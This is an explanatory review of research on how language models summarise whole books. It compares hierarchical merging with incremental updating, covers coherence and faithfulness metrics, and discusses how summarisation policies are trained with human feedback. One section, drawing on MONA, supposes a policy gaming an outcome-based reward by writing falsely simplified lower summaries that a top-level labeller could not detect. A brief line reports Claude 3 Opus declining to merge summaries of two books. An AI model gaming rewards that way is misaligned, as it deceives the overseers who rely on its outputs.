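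GPT-4's merged summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family, contains an omission of this kind. Near the end, the story "shifts to an older woman and a young man standing by a lake". Readers already know from the summary that a long-lost sister may still be alive, but they cannot tell whether she is the woman by the lake.

### Measuring coherence automatically

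Because human annotation is slow and expensive, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same errors. Their metric, BooookScore, is the share of sentences in which it finds none:

BooookScore(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [LLM(E, S, sᵢ) = "No confusion"]

For each sentence in a summary, GPT-4 receives the sentence, the full summary, and instructions that define the eight error types and include two annotated summaries as examples. It either answers "No confusion" or reports errors. The score is the share of sentences marked "No confusion", so a 40-sentence summary with errors in 6 sentences scores 34/40, or 85 percent. A sentence with three errors counts the same as a sentence with one.

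Annotators checked a mixture of human and GPT-4 annotations without knowing which was which. They accepted 79.7 percent of the human ones and 78.2 percent of GPT-4's, at least in part. The overall scores were also close, at 82.1 for updating and 89.4 for merging with human annotations, and 82.4 and 90.8 with GPT-4's. But GPT-4 occasionally labelled other kinds of error as omissions, so the total score is more reliable than its breakdown by error type.

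These checks show how often a reported error was real, but not how many errors the annotators or GPT-4 missed, because only one person annotated each summary. The score also covers only part of what labellers complained about in 2021. None of the eight error types covers omitting the book's main point, so a clear summary of *A Promised Land* that leaves out the presidency could score 100. The metric also does not check statements against the book, so it does not measure faithfulness.

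### Why merging came out ahead

The researchers then scored summaries by five models. The chunks were smaller this time, so the GPT-4 scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
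| LLaMA2-7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | failed |

Chang and colleagues attribute the advantage of merging to its simpler instructions. Merging only requires a model to summarise or combine text, while updating requires it to select content from the new chunk, remove content from the old summary and reorganise that summary if necessary. The smallest model, LLaMA2-7B, could not update summaries and copied text from the book until it reached the length limit.

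The number of revisions probably matters too. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a book of average length has 93 chunks, so the model revises its summary 92 times. Any revision, or any compression between revisions, could delete the sentence that introduces a character but keep a later sentence about them. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, the same book has three chunks and needs two revisions. Claude 2's score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9 with the larger chunks, while its score for merging barely changed.

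Updating can also make summaries of short texts less coherent. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise science-fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, either in one go or by updating in small chunks. Overlap with human summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, was 14.9 for the summaries written in one go and 13.2 or 13.7 for the updated ones, depending on chunk size. When the researchers read the summaries of one story closely, they found the updated version more disjointed. This is weak evidence that repeated revision causes some of the incoherence, since ROUGE-L only compares wording and the close reading covers a single story.

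In the researchers' reading of the summaries of *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 with larger chunks of 88,000 tokens wrote fewer vague and repetitive sentences than the GPT models, but it left out the entire story of the family's first generation and concentrated on the end of the book. These faults do not lower the BooookScore, because what remains is easy to follow.

### Readers did not simply choose the more coherent summary

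Merging was more coherent but less detailed. The four annotators compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, one by each method, without knowing which was which:

| Question | Preferred updating | Preferred merging | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has the better level of detail? | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Which has the better structure and pacing? | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Which is more logical and understandable? | 38 | 53 | 9 |
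| Which is better overall? | 44 | 54 | 2 |

The result for detail is clear, but the overall margin of ten could easily be chance, although the merged summaries had far fewer errors per sentence. Some annotators chose the more detailed summary despite finding it less coherent. Chang and colleagues conclude that these overall judgements are highly subjective and do not correlate with BooookScore.

If labellers comparing two summaries choose the less coherent one nearly half the time because it has more detail, a reward model trained on their choices will give coherence little weight. Reinforcement learning against that reward model would then do little to make summaries more coherent.

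The effect was probably smaller in the book project. Labellers usually compared summaries from the same policy, which would differ less in detail than summaries from two different methods. Their guidelines also listed coherence as a main criterion and told them to allow for length. But each choice still combined coherence, coverage and accuracy in one judgement, and the reward was based only on these choices.

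A reward based only on BooookScore, which measures coherence, would favor coherence over detail. A policy could raise its score by leaving out every character and event that needs an explanation. Overall preferences at least reflect that readers want to know what happens in the book. To improve coherence without losing detail, developers probably need to measure the two separately and decide how much each should count.

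It is also unclear how much training could improve the merging step. Chang and colleagues prompted the models but did not train them on feedback about merged summaries. The 2021 policy had such training and its summaries still read as lists, but it was built on GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Wu and colleagues thought more reinforcement learning on the top task could in theory make the summaries coherent, though they found training at the higher levels difficult.

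### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover parts of this question, but none of those below repeats the annotation of whole-book summaries with current models.

Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared merging and updating again in *BookAsSumQA*, using GPT-4o-mini and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 30 books. Each summary covered one aspect of the book, such as romance or mystery, in at most 300 tokens. A model then answered questions about that aspect from the summary alone. With GPT-4o-mini, answers scored 22.5 on ROUGE-1 from merged summaries and 21.9 from updated ones. Merging also scored slightly higher with Llama, and with GPT-4o-mini it scored slightly higher on short, medium and long books.

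These scores measure content and don't directly measure coherence. They suggest that updating doesn't always preserve more useful detail. The short length limit may explain the difference from the earlier study, since a running summary of 300 tokens has little room for the extra detail that annotators liked. The gap is small, and Miyazato and colleagues did not compare their metric with human judgements.

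In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used an automatic checker to look for contradictions, such as a character whose appearance changes. The checker found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two systems that divide the writing into several steps had 0.67 and 1.03. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because these systems may also rely on weaker models.

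The number of errors per story grew roughly in proportion to length. Many contradictions appeared far from the fact they contradicted. The average distance was 31 percent of the story for errors about geography and 5 percent for confusions about who is narrating. A model writing a story of this length can normally still read its own opening, so splitting a text into parts cannot be the only cause of such errors. The low rate for GPT-5 suggests that better models make far fewer of them, at least in stories of this length. Length may still matter for summaries, since models lost their lead in coherence on the longest papers in the comparison with human writers described earlier.

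Li and colleagues also tested how well people notice contradictions by planting 1,000 of them in 200 stories and asking two professional novelists to find them. The novelists found 17 percent, while the automatic checker found 55 percent. The novelists probably read quickly, since they finished all the stories within two days for a dollar a story. Contradictions should also be easier to spot in a one-page summary. Even so, annotators who read each summary once have probably missed some, and labellers comparing summaries under time pressure may miss some too. A reward model trained on the labellers' choices cannot learn to penalise errors they did not notice.

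## Why does missing context produce false statements?

A model that sees only part of a book can misreport events as well as omit the connections between them. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, where someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage in its leaf task and summarised the request as one for "her hand in marriage".

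Marriage was a reasonable guess from the passage alone. Wu and colleagues describe such errors as a general weakness of their set-up, because the model writes each summary from local context without having read the rest of the book.

Labellers higher in the tree would not correct the mistake, because they judged each summary only against its input. Once the leaf summary reports a proposal, a height-1 summary that correctly mentions a dance counts as inaccurate. A careful labeller might wonder why nobody mentions an engagement afterwards, but the task does not include the passage needed to find out.

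The error can therefore lower the policy's reward only in the leaf task, and only if the labeller there has more context than the model. Labellers often had more context for a book's opening passages, which they usually read in order. For a passage from the middle, the labeller had the same few paragraphs and earlier summaries as the model, and could easily make the same mistake.

### When a passage is not enough

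The request for her hand is ambiguous only when read without the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues also discuss details that become important much later, and themes that no single chapter summary would record. The model could be given earlier summaries as previous context, reread each passage in a second pass after summarising the whole book, or use retrieval to search the original text for passages relevant to what it is writing. The book project used only previous context, so the case for the other two remedies relies mostly on reasoning about how they would work.

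Previous context is enough to resolve an ambiguous passage if an earlier summary mentions a ball, but not if the only clue comes later, such as the couple dancing on the next page. A second pass could help in that case, because the model would have later context showing that no engagement follows. Retrieval would need to return the neighbouring pages, since the same passage would still be ambiguous. Longer leaf passages are probably the simplest solution. Some later work uses chunks of 8,000 tokens, which are longer than most chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*.

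In a mystery, a detail can look trivial until the solution. Leaving the gardener's key out of an early summary doesn't make that summary false, but it can make a later one false. When the model reaches the detective's explanation, it has no record of the key and may give the wrong account of how the murderer got in. Previous context doesn't solve this, because the earlier summaries omit the key. A second pass suits this problem best, since the model would reread the early chapters knowing the solution. Retrieval could also work if the search covered the whole book, because the detective's explanation would normally mention the key, which could then be used as a search term.

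A theme such as growing resentment is harder to recover if it appears only in small details. The earlier summaries don't contain those details, and a second pass would help only if the first had already suggested the theme. A search has the same problem, because a cold reply and a forgotten birthday may share no words. Miyazato and colleagues included retrieval systems in their comparison of book summaries, but gave each one a query that named the aspect to summarise, which requires someone to know the theme in advance. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of dividing the book might ease some of these problems, but doubted it would solve this one.

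### Wrong characters and borrowed facts

Wu and colleagues listed the problems labellers had reported, roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters came first. The policy attributed actions to the wrong character and often got relationships wrong. It sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even the book's author. Misread pronouns and long dialogues made these errors worse, and joining summaries together probably did too. A passage may call someone "she" for several pages, so a model that starts reading there has to guess who she is.

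A language model can misidentify characters even when the text names them. *Story Ribbons* (2025), which describes a tool for visualising the storylines of novels, reports that a model often failed to recognise Jane, Jane Bennet and Miss Bennet as one person. The tool's developers added a step in which a second model groups the different names. This second pass takes little compute because it works on a list of characters instead of the whole book, but it can't determine who "she" is in a particular passage.

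A model can also get two characters' names right but reverse their roles. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) gives an example from *The Lord of the Rings*. In the film script, Saruman uses a seeing-stone to observe Sauron, but GPT-4o-mini's summary has Sauron observing Saruman. The paper's method splits a summary into single statements, checks each one, and has the model revise the summary using the results. The revised summaries scored higher than those of two older models on two collections of film scripts, including when the older models used hierarchical merging. Because the models differed, it is hard to tell how much the checking contributed.

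Some of the policy's summaries included quotations that misrepresented a character, such as words spoken by someone disguised as another person. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in dialogue summaries, has a similar category called "viewpoint distortion", where a summary presents a speaker's statement as fact. It classifies misread ambiguous phrases, like the request for a hand, as "wrong linking".

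The policy also filled gaps with facts from its pretraining. One summary used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars*, which is true but was not in the passage. A summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, mentioned characters from the trilogy who are not in the prequel. The policy also once replaced a fictional actor with a real one. Labellers can catch these errors in a leaf task more easily than the marriage proposal error, because the added names are not in the passage. But if they miss one, the policy treats it as part of the story at the next level.

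### How many claims in book summaries are false?

Labellers in the Goodreads test rated the accuracy of whole summaries, so their ratings do not show how many statements were false. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) counted false statements in summaries by five later models. They hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent books for pleasure. The books were nearly all novels and averaged 121,000 tokens.

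The models summarised the books by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split each summary into separate claims that made sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. An annotator who knew the book judged each claim, gave a reason, and quoted evidence where possible. This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, even though the annotators had already read the books. The study covered 3,158 claims from 130 summaries. A second annotator also judged 115 claims from two of the books and agreed with the first on 91 percent of them.

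| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful (%) | False (%) | Partly supported (%) | Impossible to verify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 4.6 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.7 |

Claude 3 Opus declined to merge the partial summaries of two books, so its results cover 24 books. Only four or five of the 130 summaries (the paper gives both figures) contained only faithful claims.

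If missing context caused most of the errors, larger chunks should reduce them, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 3 Opus had the largest chunks and did best, but GPT-4 made fewer false claims with small chunks than GPT-4 Turbo did with large ones. The models also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of chunk size. Claude 3 Opus could often read the entire book at once, and 9 percent of its claims were still false or only partly supported, so missing context is not the only cause. It may matter more for the order of events. Annotators complained about chronology in 33 and 36 percent of summaries by the two models with large chunks, compared with 46 to 62 percent for the other three.

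Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the false claims. About 39 percent concerned the state of a character or relationship, and 32 percent concerned an event. One summary of the novel *Divine Rivals* stated that Roman Kitt was under pressure from his father to join the family business. In the book, his father bribes people to get Roman the job he wants. Claims about causes and claims about the book as a whole each made up 11 percent, and claims about characters' thoughts and feelings made up most of the rest. The books directly contradicted 37 percent of the false claims. For half of the false claims, annotators had to reason from indirect evidence, which is difficult with only one passage.

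Some errors came from text outside the story, such as author biographies and acknowledgements, which the researchers had left in the books. This material influenced 19 to 35 percent of the summaries by every model except Claude 3 Opus. One summary described themes of the digital age in a novel that is not set in the modern world, apparently because the author's social media accounts appear at the end. Merging makes this mistake more likely because the last chunk of a book may contain little except such material. The model that merges the summaries must then detect that one of them is not about the story.

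Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could detect false claims, using 723 claims about seven books, of which 69 were false. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the model flags. A perfect detector scores 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 when it received the five passages that best matched the wording of the claim, and 0.26 when it received quotations chosen by the annotators. With the entire book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58.

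The low score with human-chosen quotations shows how much a passage can depend on its context. The quotations often used pronouns where the claims used names, and someone who had not read the book often could not judge a claim from the quotations alone. Claims about themes were especially hard to check this way. One annotator could tell immediately whether such a claim was true but struggled to find a quotation to prove it, because the themes were mostly implicit.

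### Returning to the source when merging

Merging can also amplify errors in the lower summaries, and Ou and Lapata designed context-aware hierarchical merging to reduce this. They compared three ways of choosing source passages:

- Extract: a separate model, trained for this purpose, picks up to 20 important sentences from each chunk.
- Retrieve: a search program uses the chunk's summary as a query and keeps the best-matching passages, each about 100 tokens long.
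- Cite: the model cites numbered passages as it writes its summary, and the program keeps the ones it cites most often.

The merging model receives either both the summaries and the passages (Support) or only the passages (Replace). This gives six variants. In Ou and Lapata's test, the plot summaries of the novels came from SuperSummary, a subscription study-guide service, and experts wrote the summaries of the court documents. Every text was over 100,000 tokens. The Llama models could take in 128,000 tokens, but the researchers used chunks of 8,000 so that there would be enough merging steps to study.

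The table shows two of their measures for the 70-billion-parameter model on novels. AlignScore measures how well a summary agrees with the source text. PRISMA splits the model's summary and the human one into single facts and measures how well the two sets match, so both missing information and unsupported statements lower the score.

| Merging method | AlignScore | PRISMA |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 57.8 | 42.2 |
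| Extract, Support | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, Support | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, Support | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Extract, Replace | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cite, Replace | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Replacing the summaries raised agreement with the source but badly reduced coverage. A 100-token passage from a novel may cover one event, while a summary of the same length can mention several. Ou and Lapata found that the Replace summaries often included casual dialogue and scene descriptions. These details can be accurate, so AlignScore does not penalise them. Coverage fell less for court documents, where PRISMA dropped from 48.2 to between 40.6 and 43.8.

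Raising the merging model's input limit recovered only part of the loss. With the eight-billion-parameter model, increasing the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the PRISMA score of Retrieve with Replace on novels from 23.3 to 27.9. Retrieve with Support had scored 38.4 with the original limit.

Support is the better choice for novels, but the evidence that it makes summaries more faithful is limited. It barely changed AlignScore, and the higher PRISMA scores could partly reflect better coverage. When Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand, 73 percent were correct for Extract with Support, 59 percent for ordinary merging and 49 percent for Extract with Replace. Judging by the percentages, the ordinary summary probably had about 22 claims, so the improvement from Support may be only about three claims.

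Later systems have used both approaches. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) gives the merging model the chunk summaries as its main material, along with supporting context for proofreading and resolving conflicts. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from many documents and replaces summaries with source text. Losing coverage may matter less there because the system can use the question to decide which information to keep.

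### Detecting errors in long summaries

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether newer models can detect false statements in summaries of much longer passages. Its 600 test summaries cover extracts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels and the English books in BookSum. Half of the summaries contain errors. Language models made some of these errors naturally and introduced others by deliberately altering accurate human-written summaries. The eight types of error include wrong characters, reversed logic, false causes and invented events.

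The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over accurate and inaccurate summaries, so that guessing scores 50.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on this task | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

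The paper concludes that accuracy tends to fall as texts get longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better on the longer ones. There were only 100 summaries at each of the two greatest lengths, so differences of a few points mean little. Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy far more than any change of length lowered that of the large models, although the fine-tuning examples contained the same kinds of planted error as the test. A common mistake was to reject a true general statement because the model could not connect it to the specific actions and dialogue that supported it. Accurate statements about themes are therefore difficult to verify as well as to write.

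Retrieval again gave mixed results. The researchers matched short segments of each summary to parts of the novel and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 81 to 83 percent, but the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, fell from 68 to 51 percent. Each additional segment is another chance to wrongly reject an accurate summary. If its errors were independent, a model that correctly accepts 97 percent of true segments would accept an accurate summary of 20 segments only 54 percent of the time.

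People tend to make the opposite mistake. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of short summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A summary with one false sentence should count as unfaithful, but if its other two sentences are true, the average is 0.67, and a person may accept it because it is mostly right.

To find out which rule people followed, Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence separately. The human labels matched the average sentence score more closely than the lowest score with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had accepted, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

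These summaries averaged only about two to eight sentences, and their labellers had the source text. If labellers in the book project had the same tendency, they might well have preferred a leaf summary with good coverage and one false sentence to a less informative one that was entirely true.

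## Why was it hard to train the upper levels of the tree?

A policy could best learn to turn a list of events into a connected story from the composition tasks near the top of the tree, because only their input spans much of the book. Yet Wu and colleagues found that policies trained on the whole tree wrote no better book summaries than policies trained on the first subtree, which covers about 5 percent of a book.

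The last 175-billion-parameter policy the team trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite having more data. The team had already seen this in labellers' ratings of individual tasks. They committed to using the earlier policy for their other results before running the Goodreads test, so the choice did not depend on the book ratings. They suggest several reasons why training on the whole tree did not help, but have no good explanation for the decline.

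### Errors build up

In a tree with four levels, a statement from the book is summarised four times before it reaches the final summary. Suppose, for illustration, that each round keeps a statement correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the statement is correct in the final summary is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A labeller checking any single round would find nine in ten statements correct, even though about a third of those in the final summary would be wrong.

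Assuming independence may be too optimistic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers during a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth step. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not. The book policy also read its own earlier summaries, including their mistakes, and wrote each new summary without any such reasoning. However, the experiments tested the execution of many steps in sequence, not summarising.

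Compression can also remove errors. *RAPTOR* (2024) describes a system that builds trees of summaries for a search program to use. One summary described two characters as sisters, although the text below it did not state or imply this. The developers reviewed the higher summaries and found that such invented details had not spread upwards. They were generally minor, and minor details are likely to disappear in the next round of summarising. The false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* is more likely to survive, because a proposal looks important to the plot.

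### The policy changes its own inputs

The policy's summaries at one level of the tree become its inputs at the next level up, so training that changes the summaries also changes those inputs. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It also affects the reward model, which was trained on comparisons made on older inputs. The shift is greatest high in the tree and late in the book, where the input depends on the largest number of earlier summaries.

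The team did not systematically measure the shift, but two findings suggest the policy handled it fairly well. More training on leaf tasks generally improved ratings at height 1, so the gain from better inputs apparently outweighed any harm from their being unfamiliar. The first-subtree policy also summarised whole books as well as the others, although its training included no tasks above height 1. Neither finding shows whether the reward model's scores for the higher tasks, which were used to train the policy, were reliable.

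The experiment by Jeong and colleagues on running summaries of scientific papers shows how serious the problem can become. One version of their model learned by imitating summaries prepared in advance, then had to revise its own summaries up to 25 times. After the final revision, the papers supported only 75 percent of the claims in its summaries and contradicted 12 percent. For the same model without training, the figures were 98 percent and less than 1 percent. For versions trained on their own summaries through reinforcement learning, the papers still supported 97 to 98 percent of the claims.

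Jeong and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulated across revisions. The summaries the model imitated may also have contributed, if whoever prepared them knew things missing from the model's input. Either way, the result supports training a policy on inputs it wrote itself.

### Labellers disagree more when the input is poor

Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other less when they judged the input to a task less coherent. A labeller who cannot tell what happened in the lower summaries has little basis for deciding which new summary is more accurate.

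Disagreement among labellers also weakens the reward signal. Under the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used, if the reward model predicts that 77 percent of labellers will prefer one summary, it scores that summary 1.2 points higher than the other. If disagreement lowers that share to 60 percent, the difference shrinks to 0.4 points. (These percentages are illustrative, since the paper does not say how far agreement fell.) With the KL penalty unchanged, the policy gains only a third as much reward from writing the better summary. The signal is therefore weakest at the top of the tree, where the policy most needs to learn how to connect events.

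Wu and colleagues suggest that they may have moved up the tree too early, before the lower summaries were good enough to judge from.

### What the researchers could and could not rule out

The policy may also have had too little practice on leaf tasks, which made up only about a third of the episodes on the full tree, far below their share in a real book. Labellers rated the best full-tree policy above the best first-subtree policy on higher-level tasks and below it on lower-level ones, but rated the two policies' book summaries about equally. This is consistent with gains at the top of the tree cancelling out losses at the bottom.

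It does not explain the decline in the last policy, however, because that policy's ratings were worse at every height. Wu and colleagues therefore doubt this explanation, but they leave open the possibility that the last policy was better at composition and looked worse only because its lower-level summaries gave it poorer material.

The researchers first guessed that the behavioural cloning model or the reward model had deteriorated. They compared both with versions trained only on first-subtree data and found no significant loss of accuracy on the lower tasks. This makes a general deterioration unlikely, but a reward model that passes this test can still inaccurately score the new summaries that a policy writes during training. The researchers concluded that the problem was probably elsewhere in the reinforcement learning.

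A simpler explanation is that the training settings may have been poorly chosen. The team did little tuning for the largest models because of the computing required, and chose learning rates only very roughly. They also could not rule out a bug in the training code or chance variation between runs. The decline in one policy is therefore weak evidence that training the upper levels is harmful. The lack of improvement is better supported, since the first-subtree policy also did slightly better on NarrativeQA and on most BookSum measures.

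### A reward for each task alone

Several of these difficulties are connected to the choice to reward the policy on each task only for that task's summary, judged against its direct input. Training at the top of the tree therefore could not directly teach the policy what to keep at the bottom level, or how to correct mistakes in the lower summaries.

Rewarding each task separately makes it clear which summary earned each reward, and it lets a labeller judge a leaf summary against the book's text. *MONA* (2025) makes a more general case for this kind of training. A system rewarded for the eventual outcome of many steps can learn a sequence of steps that together score highly in a way nobody intended. Optimising each step only for its own immediate reward removes the incentive to set up such a sequence.

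The book tree could have had this problem if rewards had passed down from the top while labellers still judged only the direct input. A policy could then have raised its final score by writing leaf summaries that told a simpler and tidier story than the book. The labeller at the top would have seen a coherent summary that was faithful to its input, and could not have noticed that the story was wrong. Separate rewards for the leaves would have discouraged this, but the policy would have had to trade one reward against the other.

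MONA addresses this by having the judge base the reward for each step on how useful the step is likely to be later, while the system still considers only its immediate reward. For books, a labeller could favour a leaf summary that mentions the gardener's key because it might matter to the mystery. A labeller who has read only a few paragraphs would often guess wrong, so this would probably work best if they could also see an outline of the whole plot.

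### The alternatives and what they cost

Wu and colleagues considered judging each summary against the part of the book it covers. The main drawback would be the time labellers spent reading. The reading times in the table are estimated for the example book of 120,000 tokens from the labellers' speed on leaf passages, 2.5 minutes for 600 tokens.

| Height of the task | Reading its input | Reading the part of the book it covers |
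|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 3 hours |
| 3 (top) | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

The last column is an upper limit, since labellers would go back to the book only when something was unclear. But they would miss errors that look plausible, such as the marriage proposal, unless they also checked some passages at random.

Another option is to generate whole trees during training, instead of preparing most of each tree in advance. The policy would then train on the same kind of input it gets in use, but each top task would take much more computation, because the policy would have to write 223 other summaries first. If every summary counted as one episode, a run of 150,000 episodes would cover about 670 books and include only 670 top tasks. Wu and colleagues also ask whether it would help to keep updating the reward model during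 training, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. That would keep the reward model up to date with the policy's latest writing, but it would bring back the quality control problems that led OpenAI to work in batches.

With longer episodes, the reward for a leaf summary would also include the reward for later summaries. But longer episodes cover fewer trees for the same computation, give the reward model less familiar text, and make it harder to tell which summary led to the reward. If a final summary scores badly, any of 224 steps could be responsible.

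### Later experiments with shared rewards

Researchers have since tested shared rewards on models that read a text in chunks while rewriting a running summary. In most of this work, the reward comes from answering questions correctly. A program can check the answers, so the experiments do not need people to judge the summaries.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version. Its model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, keeps a summary of about 1,000 tokens, and answers a question at the end. It makes several attempts at each question, and all the summaries come from the current policy. An attempt gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each summary receives its attempt's reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that question. If six of eight attempts succeed, every summary in those six gets 0.25 and every summary in the other two gets −0.75.

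The trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 80 percent of questions correctly for texts of 7,000 tokens and 76 percent for texts of 896,000. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell substantially as texts got longer. The training also seemed to help with ordinary summaries, although it had not included any. On government reports, the trained model's average ROUGE recall (the share of the reference summary's wording that it reproduced) was 21.8, compared with 19.0 for the original model. On meeting transcripts, the figures were 31.4 and 29.1. But the original model read these texts without a running summary, so the gains may come partly from that difference. Recall also tends to favour longer summaries.

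Giving every summary in an attempt the same credit is crude. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that several attempts can reach the correct answer and earn the same reward, even though some of their final summaries are much more useful than others. To assign credit more precisely, *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) adds rewards for individual steps, and *Mem-T* (2026) passes the final reward back through a tree of memory operations.

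Jeong and colleagues tested how much it helps to reward each revision as well as the final answers. Their full system, which did both, scored 66 percent on questions about scientific papers, compared with 54 percent with a reward only for the final answers. The gap was wider, at 49 percent to 32 percent, for details that appeared only near the beginning of a paper, which the model had to keep through at least 13 more revisions before it needed them.

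The improvement depended heavily on timing. The best version phased out the step rewards about halfway through training. Phasing them out earlier or later gave 61 percent, and keeping them throughout gave 57 percent. If a book policy were equally sensitive, Wu and colleagues' informal schedule could have made its performance much worse.

Jeong and colleagues also found a drawback to rewarding only the final result. In a second experiment, a model took notes during a conversation on what a simulated user wanted, and an assistant relied on those notes. When the model was rewarded only for its last set of notes, that set scored 8.8 out of 10, close to the full system's 9.0. But the assistant satisfied users less than it did with no notes, because the earlier notes contained false assumptions and omissions that did not affect the reward. If a policy for summarizing books were rewarded only for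 its final summary, its lower-level summaries could similarly contain errors and omissions, and people need those summaries to trace a statement back to the text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, changed what a good summary has to do. Their two-billion-parameter model summarises the history of another model's work on a long task. During training, a third model tries to reconstruct missing parts of that history using the summary, and the summary earns more reward when the reconstruction is better. They compared this with a reward based on a model's direct judgement of the summary's quality:

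| Test | No training | Reward for judged quality | Reward for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Fixing software | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Questions about past conversations | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

On the last test, training on judged quality made the summaries less useful than no training. This shows that summaries can score well with a judge while losing information that someone needs later, although the judge here was a model and might miss different things than a person would. Reconstruction would be a poor reward for summarising novels unless it were changed, because it gives as much credit for a description of the furniture as for a turning point in the plot.

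## Is decomposition still needed when a model can read the whole book?

Wu and colleagues split books into small tasks so that each task would fit in a short context window and labellers would not have to read whole books. Longer windows have removed the first reason for most books. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, traces the growth in context windows from GPT-2's 1,024 tokens to GPT-5.4's one million, about ten times the length of the first *Harry Potter* book.

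Reading a book in one pass takes more computation than splitting it. In the standard design, the model relates every token to every earlier one, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length. A book of 120,000 tokens has about 7.2 billion such pairs, while the 224 calls of the example tree, each with a 2,048-token window, have at most 0.47 billion. But this is only part of the total computation, and many newer models relate each token to only some of the others, so saving computation is no longer a strong reason on its own to split a novel.

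### One pass against chunks

The most direct comparison uses character profiles, which are narrower than plot summaries. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models describe the main characters of 126 novels published in 2022 and 2023. For the 47 novels with fewer than 120,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo wrote each profile in three ways: in one pass, by hierarchical merging and by incremental updating.

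Another model, Llama 3, compared each profile with one written by literary experts and scored from 1 to 5 how well the facts agreed. Its scores correlated fairly well with human scores on 50 profiles (0.75, where 1 is perfect). In a second test, GPT-4-Turbo used the profiles to answer multiple-choice questions about why a character had made a decision.

| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average | Correct answers about motives (%) |
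|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 | 56.8 |
| Merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 51.9 |
| Updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 61.1 |

The one-pass method gave the most accurate profiles on all four measures. The updating method did best on the questions about motives, but its lead over the one-pass method is probably due to chance. The percentages fit a set of 162 questions, which would make the lead seven questions.

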